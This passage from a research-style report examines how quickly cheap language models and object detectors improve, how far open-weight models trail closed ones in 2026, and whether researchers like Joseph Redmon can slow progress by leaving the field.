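A task's age is only a rough guide to which rate applies. Paper summarisation was already an established research problem when general language models changed how people did it, and a task's cost can start falling quickly again after such a change. Most of the data behind these ranges stop in 2025, so the ranges would not reflect any acceleration during 2026.

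## What keeps the gains coming, and what could end them?

Cheap models improve partly through research on small models and partly because their developers borrow from expensive ones. In language models, many of the largest gains in training efficiency appear only with large budgets, so small developers have depended heavily on borrowing. Developers of object detectors made more progress with small tricks of their own. If companies stopped training larger models, cheap ones would probably keep improving for some years, but more slowly as developers ran out of things to borrow.

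### Small tricks or spillover

One explanation for cheap progress is that many people publish small discoveries made on ordinary hardware, and others combine them. YOLOv4 is a good example. If all cheap progress came this way, cheap models would keep improving even if nobody trained another expensive one.

The other explanation is spillover from large-scale work. Developers can start from a network that a richer company has trained, as the RF-DETR team did with DINOv2, or borrow a training method such as the Muon optimiser. They can also distil a large model into a small one, or replace a specialised model with a general one, as happened with paper summaries.

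*RF-DETR* used a form of distillation to train a sister model that outlines objects. SAM 2, a larger model from Meta, drew the outlines for the training images in Objects365. The sister model's smallest version scored 40.3 AP on COCO's outline test at 3.4 ms per image, while the medium YOLO11 scored 38.5 at 6.9 ms. *RF-DETR* doesn't separate the effect of SAM 2's outlines from that of the DINOv2 backbone, but both came from large models.

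Some of these kinds of borrowing depend more on expensive models than others. A small team could invent an optimiser, but it would struggle to train its own DINOv2 or SAM 2.

### Looking for a 22,000-fold gain

Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated that better methods cut the compute needed to train a language model to a given standard 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find out which methods were responsible. (Gundlach and Lynch also worked on the price study discussed in the previous section.)

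The team trained a Transformer with 3.6 million weights, changed one part at a time and compared how much compute each version needed to reach the same loss. Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text.

| Change | Gain in training efficiency |
|---|---|
| Normalising before each block, not after it | 1.87-fold |
| AdamW optimiser in place of SGD | 1.67-fold |
| Newer way of encoding word positions | 1.44-fold |
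| Newer activation function | 1.17-fold |
| Different learning-rate schedule | Less than 1.05-fold |

Multiplying the separate gains, including the one from replacing an older type of network with the Transformer, gives a predicted improvement of 21.7-fold. The measured improvement from the complete old system to the complete new one was only 7.9-fold.

They explain the shortfall with an analogy. A Model T engine might run worse in a modern car than it did in a Model T, so swapping engines would exaggerate the modern engine's contribution. YOLOv4's developers also found that a part's value depended on the parts around it. When they added parts to an older system, two changes that each lowered accuracy alone raised it in combination.

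The exact shortfall is uncertain. The 7.9 figure comes from curves fitted to many training runs, while using individual runs gives 5.9. For the newer Transformer parts alone, the prediction was 3.55-fold, but the estimate is 1.33-fold from the fitted curves and 2.7-fold from individual runs.

Gundlach and colleagues then added estimates from other research for mixture-of-experts designs (twofold), better data (threefold) and better ways of splitting text into tokens (1.6-fold). That brings the total to about 76-fold, still 290 times too small to explain Ho and colleagues' estimate.

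### Gains that grow with the budget

To look for the rest, the team trained Transformers and LSTMs of many sizes, none with more than 29 million weights. An LSTM, the leading type of language network before the Transformer, reads text one piece at a time and keeps a running memory of it. For each type, they fitted a curve:

loss = 1.9 + A × compute^(−α)

The 1.9 is the loss no model can remove, because text is never fully predictable. The exponent α was 0.067 for LSTMs and 0.093 for Transformers, so halving the removable part of the loss takes about 31,000 times more compute with an LSTM and about 1,700 times more with a Transformer.

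The Transformer's advantage is therefore scale-dependent, growing with the compute budget. It needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. At the budgets typical of 2017, the curves imply 77 times less. Updating the Transformer's other parts barely changed its scaling exponent, from 0.089 to 0.093, so those improvements reduce the compute needed by roughly the same factor at any budget.

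Another scale-dependent gain came from correcting a mistake about how to divide extra compute between a larger model and more training text. Kaplan and colleagues (2020) recommended putting most of it into model size, so that ten times the compute meant a model 5.4 times as large and 1.9 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) found that the two should grow equally, by a factor of about 3.2 each. Following the older rule wastes more compute as budgets grow.

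Extending the curves to a typical 2023 budget of 1.3 × 10^22 operations gives this breakdown:

| Source | Gain | Share of the total, on a log scale |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352-fold | 72% |
| Better balance of size and text | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| Everything else | 2.6-fold | 12% |
| Total | 3,360-fold | 100% |

The shares use logarithms because the gains multiply. The two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the total.

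The steady gains may therefore come from a few inventions that become more valuable as budgets grow, rather than from a stream of new ones. Recent Transformers appear to gain 63% in efficiency each year when compared with LSTMs, but their advantage over a plain Transformer stays constant at twofold.

Gundlach and colleagues estimate that, for models trained with 10^16 operations, algorithms may have improved only 20-fold in a decade, less than the 32-fold they expect from faster chips. But training AlexNet in 2012 took about 50 times as many operations, and most small developers can use more than 10^16.

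Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* uses a more realistic budget of 10^18 operations. At that budget, efficiency doubled about every 13 months, compared with every seven months when budgets grew. Those figures come from an earlier version of the Gundlach paper. Almost all the progress at the fixed budget came from the switch to Transformers, which was a one-time gain.

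### How far to trust small experiments

The range of the team's experiments includes 10^17 operations, and the 2023 budget is 130,000 times larger. Over that distance, small errors in the curves greatly change the total. When the team made the difference between the two exponents 25% smaller or larger, the total ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. An earlier conference abstract for *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* put the total at 6,930-fold, about twice the current figure.

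This method also relies on small models, and the mistake in the 2020 rule came partly from studying models that were too small. The 3,360-fold total is therefore best treated as a rough estimate. The finding that Transformers gain more from extra compute is better supported, because earlier researchers saw the same pattern in speech models.

The 22,000-fold gain that the experiments try to explain is also uncertain. Whitfill (2025) argues that this figure may be about ten times too high, because newer models also tended to use more compute. If that is right, the experiments account for all of the smaller gain.

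Better data could also account for more of the gains than Gundlach and colleagues allowed. They ran no experiments on data, and their study stops in 2023, before companies began training models to reason at length. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that better data may explain most software progress.

Some evidence points to faster progress without spillover. *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, credits Muon alone with roughly a twofold gain. It also reports a saving of more than tenfold on HellaSwag, a common-sense test, without distillation or synthetic data. A tenfold saving is within the team's limit of 100-fold for small models, but a few more gains of that size would exceed it.

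Other evidence suggests that scale matters more. Forethought cites two papers that estimate the benefit of mixture-of-experts designs at sevenfold and twentyfold, and both found that it grows with compute. Both estimates are well above the twofold gain that Gundlach and colleagues assumed.

Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, argues that the bias from scale-dependent methods is small when companies compare each year's methods with the previous year's, because budgets don't grow much in a year. In an example with invented numbers, holding compute fixed lowers the measured gain from about 3.3-fold to 2.5-fold. This is a good answer for a company that already has an enormous budget, but it doesn't help a developer with a thousandth of that budget, who may never be able to use a method that works only at large scale.

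### What detectors add

Object detectors provide the best evidence that small tricks produce gains. Most of YOLOv4's lead over YOLOv3-SPP came from training changes that its team tested on single GPUs. D-FINE's medium model scored slightly higher on COCO than RF-DETR's medium model, without using DINOv2 and with only slightly more than half as many weights.

A lead on COCO does not always carry over to other photos. D-FINE lost most of its lead over RT-DETR on the 100 other datasets, while RF-DETR's lead over LW-DETR hardly changed, at 2.1 points on COCO and 1.9 on the others. The reason may be that general features learned from a huge collection of photos carry over better than careful tuning. But the nano version of RF-DETR kept only 0.7 points of its 5.1-point lead, so the pattern may not hold.

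Building on a large company's model doesn't always help. With Google's SigLIP 2 as the backbone, RF-DETR scored 50.4, below the 52.3 it got with LW-DETR's original backbone. SAM 2's backbone reached 53.6 but took more than twice as long as DINOv2's. The RF-DETR team also notes that developers of general image models seldom release versions small enough for live video. How much open-source tools gain from large companies' models therefore depends on what those companies release as well as what they train.

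Advances can also take years to reach detectors. RF-DETR came out in November 2025, but its largest gain came from DINOv2, released in 2023. A halt in 2024 to training larger image models would not have prevented that gain. Researchers introduced the Transformer in 2017, applied it to detection in DETR in 2020, and had fast versions for live video by 2024. A limit on large-scale training might therefore take two to seven years to affect detectors. The delay would probably be shorter for language models, because developers can distil a new model as soon as they have access to its outputs.

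If basic training stopped improving, about half the progress in open-weight models might continue. This rough estimate comes from Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* (perplexity is another way of expressing loss). Among open-weight reasoning models whose basic training had reached the same loss, scores on a broad capability index rose 52% as fast as the best open-weight scores (95% interval 35% to 75%). The estimate could be too optimistic, since some of the models' developers may have learned from closed models that were still getting better.

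A limit on compute could also prevent discoveries. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, a guest article by a University of Chicago researcher, reports that the largest past advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. A successor to the Transformer might look like a minor improvement, or even a step backwards, in a small experiment, so small teams would have little reason to pursue it.

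### Harder ideas and worn-out tests

Research can also slow down even when compute is not limited. Tadepalli draws on work by Bloom and colleagues (2020) on how ideas get harder to find. Researchers can make each discovery only once, and they have already made some of the easy ones, such as removing duplicate text from training data and correcting the balance between model size and the amount of training text.

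Tadepalli estimates how many times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If the number is below one, progress slows unless people keep increasing their effort. The estimate is 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52, which is too wide to show whether efficiency gains come fast enough to sustain themselves. Progress kept accelerating without more compute or human researchers in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations, which also account for how much research AI can do.

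So far, resources have grown quickly enough to hide much of this problem. Epoch AI reports that the compute used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Companies can't keep that up indefinitely, and a slowdown would reduce both the benefit of scale-dependent methods and the number of experiments researchers can run.

A worn-out benchmark can make progress appear to stop when it hasn't. It can also lead developers to waste effort, for example by tuning detectors to COCO's quirks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem with the skills that AI systems need to do AI research, which are improving quickly but becoming harder to measure. Without a good shared test, developers can't easily tell which of each other's tricks are worth copying.

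### AI as a researcher

AI systems now do some of the research, which could offset the shortage of easy ideas. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. This doesn't mean progress is eight times as fast. In *Notes* from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, Thomas Kwa argues that under standard economic assumptions, the eightfold rise in code implies that AI makes each researcher more than twice as productive.

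Progress has sped up on at least one measure, pretraining loss. In November 2026, OpenAI published the loss of 13 models on its own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast.

AI help is one possible reason, but *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) argues for a more ordinary one: OpenAI had failed to scale up basic training for two years, and then delayed research and extra compute produced gains at the same time. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that the loss had changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were almost three years apart. Because the sharp improvement followed such a long stall, the sevenfold figure is weaker evidence of a lasting acceleration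 than it seems.

Loss and capability also don't always change together. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, largely because of reinforcement learning. Conversely, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), two broader capability indices show no break to match the sudden fall in loss.

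People also disagree about why Anthropic has sped up. METR attributes 80% of the company's acceleration to AI. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts the share below 50%, using a model in which progress depends on both research labour and the compute available for experiments:

progress ∝ labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

If AI doubles the effective labour, progress speeds up by a factor of 1.46 if compute stays the same and by a factor of two if compute also doubles. Companies have good reason to double both, because more productive researchers can make use of more experiments.

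Another possibility is that training models to reason sped up progress at both OpenAI and Anthropic, but later at Anthropic. nostalgebraist observes in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and that Anthropic had a similar jump in late 2025.

Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 work on model size and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, thinks algorithms have contributed more than compute to recent gains. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he reports that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations in training. He still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. These statements are compatible because researchers need compute for experiments as well as for the final model. Also, 10^26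 operations is nearly 8,000 times the 2023 compute budget that Gundlach and colleagues used.

AI agents that do research might improve small models sooner than large ones, because experiments on small models take less compute. The YOLOv4 team trained nearly 30 detectors to find a good combination of tricks, and AI agents could try many more on the same kind of hardware. But if the agents chose combinations by their scores on COCO's validation photos, they could overfit to those photos faster than people have.

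## When do people with small budgets get what the leaders have?

A developer with a hundredth of a leading company's budget would have to wait about three years, and perhaps seven, to train an equally capable language model. If someone else publishes the weights of such a model, the wait shrinks to months. In 2026, most estimates put the best open-weight models three to eight months behind the best closed models on the market. In 2025, models that fit on a gaming graphics card took six to twelve months to match the best closed models. There is hardly any wait for fast object detectors, because developers usually publish the best ones straight away.

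### Everyone gains and the leaders stay ahead

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes two effects of cheaper training. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less to reach, so more people can afford it. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that the same money buys a better model. In 2021, $1,000 could buy 200 times as much training as that classifier needed.

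Their model turns money into performance in two steps:

performance = f_a(f_h(investment))

Here f_h is the number of operations a given sum buys, and f_a is the performance those operations produce. Better chips raise f_h, and better algorithms raise f_a. If everyone has the same chips and algorithms, and more money always buys more performance, efficiency gains never change who is ahead.

Pilz and colleagues illustrate how a new capability spreads with the example of a company that spends heavily to lead the field, a smaller firm and an individual. At first, none of them can train a model with the capability. The company can after one round of improvements, the smaller firm after two, and the individual after three. By then, the company's models are well beyond that capability.

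In practice, the leaders also raise their spending. GPT-3 cost about $4.6 million to train in 2020, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million in 2023. Leading companies have become more secretive about their methods, so smaller developers may not get the same algorithms.

The leaders' advantage shrinks when a task leaves little room for useful improvement. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a richer developer has little left to gain. A voice control system that needs to recognise only a fixed list of commands doesn't benefit from being able to recognise rare words. But in a contest such as financial trading or a lawsuit, a slightly better model can be worth a great deal.

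### How long it takes to train your own

Suppose the first developer spends C to train a model, a smaller developer has a budget of B, and the cost of matching that model falls by a factor of g each year. After t years the cost is C/gᵗ. Setting that equal to B gives the wait:

t = ln(C/B) / ln(g)

If a leading model costs $100 million (C) and a smaller group has $1 million to spend (B), the ratio is 100. With algorithms improving threefold a year and hardware 1.3-fold, the same money buys 3.9 times as much each year (g). The smaller group can then afford a model as capable as the leader's after ln(100)/ln(3.9), or about 3.4 years. Each doubling of the ratio adds about six months.

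The answer depends heavily on the rate for algorithms:

| Yearly gain from algorithms | Yearly fall in cost, with hardware | Wait with 100 times less money | Wait with 1,000 times less money |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6-fold | 7.8-fold | 2.2 years | 3.4 years |
| 3-fold | 3.9-fold | 3.4 years | 5.1 years |
| 1.5-fold | 2.0-fold | 6.8 years | 10.1 years |

Epoch AI estimated the sixfold rate from capability scores and training compute. The threefold rate is close to other estimates for language models. The slowest rate is based on the finding that many gains appear only at large scale. If small models gained at most 100-fold over eleven years, they gained at most 1.52-fold a year, so the 6.8-year figure is a minimum.

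A developer with $1 million can train much larger models than the ones that limit is based on, so the wait is probably closer to 3.4 years. The slow rate is more realistic for a hobbyist. For one with $1,000, the budget ratio is 100,000 and the wait is about 17 years.

These waits assume the small developer's budget stays the same. If the leader doubles its spending every two years, a rate Pilz and colleagues cite, it will be spending about 320 times the small developer's budget after 3.4 years. Matching that year's best model would then take the small developer another 4.2 years.

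Epoch AI's data allow a rough check of the formula. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from many benchmarks into one score. DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, came out 21 months after GPT-4 and scored higher on it, with less than a sixth of the training compute. If algorithms bring a threefold gain each year, the formula gives a wait of 20 months for that reduction in compute.

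But the formula predicts far too long a lag for another pair of models. In May 2025, a new version of DeepSeek-R1 matched the score of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was three months old. R1 had used about an eighth of the compute, and the formula predicts a 23-month lag for that difference. A company racing to be first has little reason to limit its compute, and rivals can copy an approach once they know that it works. They may also be able to train on the leader's outputs. The formula therefore works best for the few developers who get no such help.

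### What changes when someone publishes the weights

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, other people can use the model without paying to train it. They have to wait for an open-weight model to match the closed one (the open-closed lag), and then for a model that good to fit on hardware they can afford. Only one developer needs to publish, and it can't take the weights back afterwards. If nobody publishes, because of a new law or a change of company policy, the wait will again be years.

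Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models lagged the best models of any kind by an average of four months from January to May 2026. For each day, its researchers took the best open-weight model and found the latest date on which the best model of any kind was not clearly better. They counted a model as clearly better only if it came out ahead in more than 95% of repeated calculations on resampled test scores.

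That standard is generous. Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot AI released in April 2026, scored 151.6 on the ECI, between OpenAI's GPT-5 from August 2025 (150.0) and Google's Gemini 3 Pro from November 2025 (153.5), but the margins of error overlap. When the researchers required the open model's own score to be higher, the average lag rose to six months.

Open models trailed the leaders by an average of eight ECI points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI found that the best score had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so eight points is about seven months of progress. Epoch AI's earlier estimate, from October 2025, was seven points, or three months. The two estimates differ only slightly, but they don't suggest that open models were catching up.

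### One model, several lags

Estimates of how far a single open model lags behind closed ones can differ by a factor of two. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026, and several groups compared it with older closed models. CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for testing AI, judged it probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested its hacking skills. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used an index from Artificial Analysis.

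| Test | Closed model that GLM-5.2 matched | Lag (months) |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index (yaroslavvb) | GPT-5.4, March 2026 | 3.4 |
| Hacking (CAISI) | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 4.3 |
| Short hacking tasks (AISI) | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 4.3 |
| Overall ability (CAISI) | GPT-5.2, December 2025 | 6.2 |
| Long hacking exercises (AISI) | Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 6.7 |

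The two AISI results suggest that open models fall further behind when a task has many steps. AISI still thinks the lag in hacking has narrowed to four to seven months, from six to ten in its earlier tests. By October the best open-weight model was GLM-5.3, and Barry put its lag at the long end of the newer range in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and found it about eight months behind the leading models overall. Import AI (2026) reports that on AISI's short hacking tasks, the model fell between GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, which came out in August and November 2025. Chinese companies make most of the leading open-weight models, and these results are typical for them. Epoch AI calculates that the best Chinese models, open or closed, have trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of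 four to 14 months.

The difference in ability can also be large even when the lag is short, if the leaders have just made a big advance. GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis index, the same as a model only 3.4 months older, but the best closed model at the time, Claude Fable 5, scored 60.

For some purposes, though, being behind hardly matters. In *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), Mozilla compares the length of the tasks that models can complete and estimates that open models lag closed ones by about 4.4 months. Closed models could complete tasks about 1.74 times as long, but Mozilla found that either kind was adequate for jobs that take a person less than eight hours. Mozilla campaigns for open-source AI, but its estimate of the lag is close to Epoch AI's.

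Models that trail the leaders can also be capable enough to do harm. GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind in hacking, yet Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a test in which the model turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users had received the fixes. Each attack cost about $1,000.

### The position in late 2026

An open model came close to the leaders in July 2026, when Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 and promised to publish its weights within two weeks. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI research, reported that Kimi K3 ranked third on the Artificial Analysis index and expected it to be the closest an open model had come to the leaders since DeepSeek-R1. According to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), Kimi K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's main model until June, in a ranking based on which answers people preferred, and cost 40% less.

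Kimi K3 was less impressive at hacking, where joint tests by UK AISI and CAISI (2026) found that it performed significantly below the newest closed models.

By December, Moonshot AI had a newer model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. Artificial Analysis ranks it and Tencent's Hy4 as the most capable open-weight models, followed by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3. According to *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the closed models on 3 December. Amazon's open-weight model, Ergo, was 177 days behind, so a large budget doesn't guarantee a leading model.

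Doubleword's *Prediction* (2026), a half-joking forecast from June, fitted a line to one benchmark's results and showed the gap with the leaders closing completely around 3 December. It warned that a single benchmark doesn't give a full picture, then repeated the analysis on 18 benchmarks. The lag has moved up and down too much for a straight line to be a good guide.

### Why open models can look better than they are

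*How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds that open models are four to six months behind closed ones on benchmarks with public questions, but eight to ten months behind on those with private questions. Developers can tune a model to public questions, and Epoch AI thinks open developers do this more aggressively than closed ones. Its own estimate of a four-month lag is therefore probably too low.

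Old tests can also hide the leaders' progress. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that each benchmark belongs to a particular era, so it is a mistake to use one set for models of all ages. Once the best closed models answer nearly every question correctly, their scores stop rising even if the models keep improving, and open models seem to catch up. Pilz and colleagues describe a similar ceiling on real tasks, but there it makes the leaders' advantage less useful.

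Distillation may also make open models look stronger than they are. A model that trains on a leader's answers can learn to do well on similar questions without becoming as good at unfamiliar or longer tasks. The Decoder suggests that this may be why Kimi K3 did so much worse at hacking than its general rankings implied. This is plausible, but uneven scores alone can't confirm it, since a company might have put less effort into hacking.

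All these comparisons leave out models that companies haven't released, so the lag behind what leading companies use internally is longer, and outsiders can't measure it.

A reasonable estimate for late 2026 is that open models take three to six months to match a closed model on well-known public tests, and six to ten months on private tests or long tasks.

### From a data centre to a gaming card

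A model with published weights can still be expensive to run at home. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). Even compressed to about half a byte per weight, it would take up 1.5 terabytes, 47 times the memory of Nvidia's best gaming card, the RTX 5090. That card cost about $2,000 in early 2025, and an H100, a common data-centre GPU, cost at least $25,000, according to *Private LLM Inference on Consumer Blackwell GPUs* (2026).

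Epoch AI compared the best open-weight models that fit on one gaming graphics card with the best models of any kind. The open-weight models lagged by an average of 6.3 months on the Artificial Analysis index, about 7.4 on GPQA-Diamond and 7.3 on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU general knowledge test. The average lag was 12.4 months on LM Arena, where people vote for the answer they prefer.

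The Korean company LG released EXAONE 4.0, a small model with 32 billion weights, in July 2025. It scored 74% on GPQA-Diamond and 82% on MMLU-Pro. OpenAI's o1 had scored 75% and 84% on the same tests seven months earlier.

The range of 6 to 12 months runs from the leader's release to a model that fits on a gaming card, so it already includes the lag between closed and open models. Epoch AI found a three-month lag for that period, which leaves about three to nine months for developers to fit the same ability into a smaller model.

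The real wait may be longer, partly because small models store fewer facts and are more likely to be tuned to particular tests. The calculation also assumes short texts. A card with 32 gigabytes has room for about 40 billion weights if it handles 8,000 tokens at once. Reasoning models often write about 20,000, which takes more than twice as much working memory. By the same arithmetic, that lowers the limit to about 25 billion weights, too few for EXAONE 4.0 to fit.

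The estimate also dates from August 2025. Leading models have improved faster since then, so a one-year lag may now mean a larger gap in capability than it did then.

Most people don't need to own hardware to use open-weight models, because many companies run them and charge by the token. Cloutier and colleagues report that one of these companies, Fireworks, processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day. When Gundlach and colleagues plotted GPQA-Diamond scores against cost in November 2025, open-weight models offered most of the best deals at low and medium prices, while closed models had the highest scores.

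Anyone can rent a closed model on the day it goes on sale if they can pay and the owner accepts them as a customer. For someone with a small budget, the main benefits of open weights are lower prices and the freedom to run and change the model without the owner's permission.

### Why detectors are different

People with small budgets face no comparable wait for the leading real-time detectors. D-FINE, RF-DETR and YOLO26 all came with public weights, so a hobbyist could download almost the same models as a large company. Some companies may have better unpublished detectors, but there are no public scores to compare.

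People with slower hardware still have to wait for good detectors that run fast enough on it. In January 2023, the medium YOLOv8 scored 47.3 AP at 5.4 ms per image on a T4 GPU. The nano version of RF-DETR passed that score in November 2025 at 2.3 ms. Someone whose GPU was less than half as fast as a T4 could have had to wait up to 34 months for the same accuracy at the same speed. That is longer than the wait for a language model to run on a gaming card, even though the detector's weights were free from the start.

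Access to the same detector doesn't guarantee equal results, as Baidu's success in the 2020 traffic-video contest suggests. A richer user can label more photos of its own streets, run larger models and process video from more cameras. But a shop that only wants to count its customers may need none of that, and once a free detector is accurate enough for the job, the leader's better one would add little.

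## Can anyone slow the gains?

Joseph Redmon's departure from computer vision showed that one researcher can't stop progress on a tool that is cheap to build from public parts. Progress on large language models is easier to slow because the leading open-weight ones come from a few companies that need many chips, and governments can put pressure on both the companies and the chip supply. In the best-known cases, withholding a model delayed other people's access to it by between 12 days and about two years. Limiting the use of cheap detectors is more realistic than limiting their development.

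### What happened when Redmon left

Redmon announced his decision on Twitter on 20 February 2020, according to The Decoder's *Well-known AI researcher quits*. Bochkovskiy and colleagues published YOLOv4 nine weeks later, on 23 April.

The announcement came during an argument about a new rule at the large AI conference NeurIPS that authors should describe the effects of their work on society. According to Synced's *YOLO Creator Joseph Redmon Stopped CV Research Due to Ethical Concerns* (2020), Roger Grosse of the University of Toronto asked for an example of a paper that someone should hold back because of its social effects, and Redmon offered his own experience. When Grosse argued that predicting these effects was hard and best left to specialists, Redmon called this "a really bad argument".

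Redmon had been worried for some time. The 2018 YOLOv3 paper contained bleak jokes about companies harvesting personal data and armies killing people with new technology. A footnote named Google and the US Office of Naval Research as his funders. In a talk that year, he said he was "horrified" to learn that the US Army used his algorithms to help drones track targets, according to *Code No Evil*, an article in an AI newsletter.

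Redmon was talking about facial recognition when he saw "almost no upside and enormous downside risk", as the longer quotation in Torkington (2020), *Four short links*, shows. The same article wrongly applies his words to all of computer vision. He had never objected to every use of detectors, and in the YOLOv3 paper he approved of using them to count zebras in a national park.

He had also stopped well before he said so. Redmon writes on his website that he left AI research after YOLOv3, which came out in April 2018, and his list of publications has a gap from that year until 2025. The nine weeks between his tweet and YOLOv4 are therefore a poor measure of how quickly others replaced him. The two years between YOLOv3 and YOLOv4 are a better one. Redmon's own versions came out about a year apart, so his departure may have delayed the YOLO line by around a year. That is a guess from very few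 releases, and rival detectors such as EfficientDet came out in the meantime.

Bochkovskiy already had code to build on. He had copied Redmon's Darknet code in December 2016, more than three years before the tweet, according to the software index Ecosyste.ms. Synced's *YOLO Is Back! Version 4 Boasts Improved Speed and Accuracy* (2020) notes that he was known for making YOLO run on Windows. Other researchers were probably using his version before Redmon's announcement. *An Efficient and Layout-Independent Automatic License Plate Recognition System* (2019) is a possible example, but the paper was revised in 2021, so its developers could have switched to his version later.

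Glenn Jocher also had a popular version of YOLOv3, written in a different software framework, so at least two people were maintaining their own versions of Redmon's detector when he announced that he had quit. Jocher began publishing YOLOv5 on 29 May 2020, five weeks after YOLOv4, according to the timeline in Roboflow's *Responding to the Controversy about YOLOv5*. Redmon praised Bochkovskiy's work on Darknet, but when asked for his opinion of YOLOv4, he replied "doesn't matter what I think!"

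The licence-plate system also shows that a halt at YOLOv3 would have achieved little. Its developers tested YOLOv2 and YOLOv3 for finding vehicles. Both scored above 98% on a measure that combines precision and recall, so the developers chose YOLOv2, which needed less computation. That 2017 detector, which nobody could take back, was already good enough for this kind of surveillance.

### The inevitability argument

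Clark's remark about inevitability rests on several premises. If they are all true, a developer who stops will soon be replaced by another who builds much the same thing. They fit YOLOv4 much better than they fit the large language models of 2026:

| Premise | YOLOv4 in 2020 | Leading open-weight language models in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Many groups can do the work | True | False: a few companies, most of them Chinese |
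| The parts are public | True | Partly: many methods and older weights are public, but most training data isn't |
| Entry is cheap | True: one gaming card is enough for training | False: training needs a large data centre |
| Demand is strong | True | True |
| Nobody coordinates restraint | True | Mostly true, although governments restrict some chips |

The evidence for YOLOv4 is strong in every row. Baidu's team built a comparable detector within three months, mostly from other published techniques. Wang and colleagues had made YOLOv4's backbone design public in November 2019, before Redmon's tweet. As for demand, Bochkovskiy and colleagues wanted their detector to be used for jobs such as finding free parking spaces and warning drivers of collisions, on hardware cheap enough for mass use.

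The number of capable groups matters most. Suppose each group working on a detector would take an average of 24 months to finish, with the same chance of finishing in any given month. If n groups work independently, the first one finishes after an average of 24/n months. If one of ten groups quits, the average wait rises from 2.4 months to 2.7, a delay of about eight days. If one of three quits, the wait rises from eight months to 12, and if the only group quits, the detector never arrives.

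Real groups copy each other, so the numbers are only an illustration. But they show why Redmon's experience can't be applied directly to a company that trains one of the few leading open-weight models. Such a company's withdrawal could cause a noticeable delay, even though Redmon's may not have.

The last premise depends on what people choose to do. Each researcher who continues because others will do the work anyway gives everyone else in the field the same reason to continue. Synced reports that Redmon thought researchers would not develop facial recognition if enough of them considered its risks. That may be too optimistic, since companies and armies could train their own staff. But his claim is about many people stopping, so YOLO's continued development after one person left doesn't refute it.

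### What a researcher can change

A researcher who leaves may still delay the work a little, encourage others to be more careful or take their skills somewhere more useful. Redmon did the last of these. He now works at AI2 on environmental uses of AI and co-wrote *OlmoEarth* (Herzog, Bastani and colleagues, 2025). The paper presents a model that analyses satellite and other Earth data for non-profits and performed better overall than 12 comparable models.

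Several people thought Redmon could have done more good by staying in the field. One suggested he use his reputation to raise awareness of misuse, and others suggested he work on medical imaging. *Code No Evil* argued that opting out may be less powerful than shaping a field from within. That argument has some merit, since the field loses careful people when they leave. But Redmon had raised his concerns publicly for two years while his detector kept spreading, so staying had not obviously worked either.

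Facial recognition is a better example of influence. In June 2020, IBM stopped selling general-purpose facial recognition software, Amazon suspended police use of its system for a year, and Microsoft said it would not sell to US police until a federal law regulated the technology. Clark (2020), in *Import AI 201*, attributed these decisions to the politics of the time and to research on bias, above all *Gender Shades*, a two-author study that found harmful biases in several companies' systems. Individual researchers can therefore have a large effect, although in this case they did so by measuring a harm and publishing the results.

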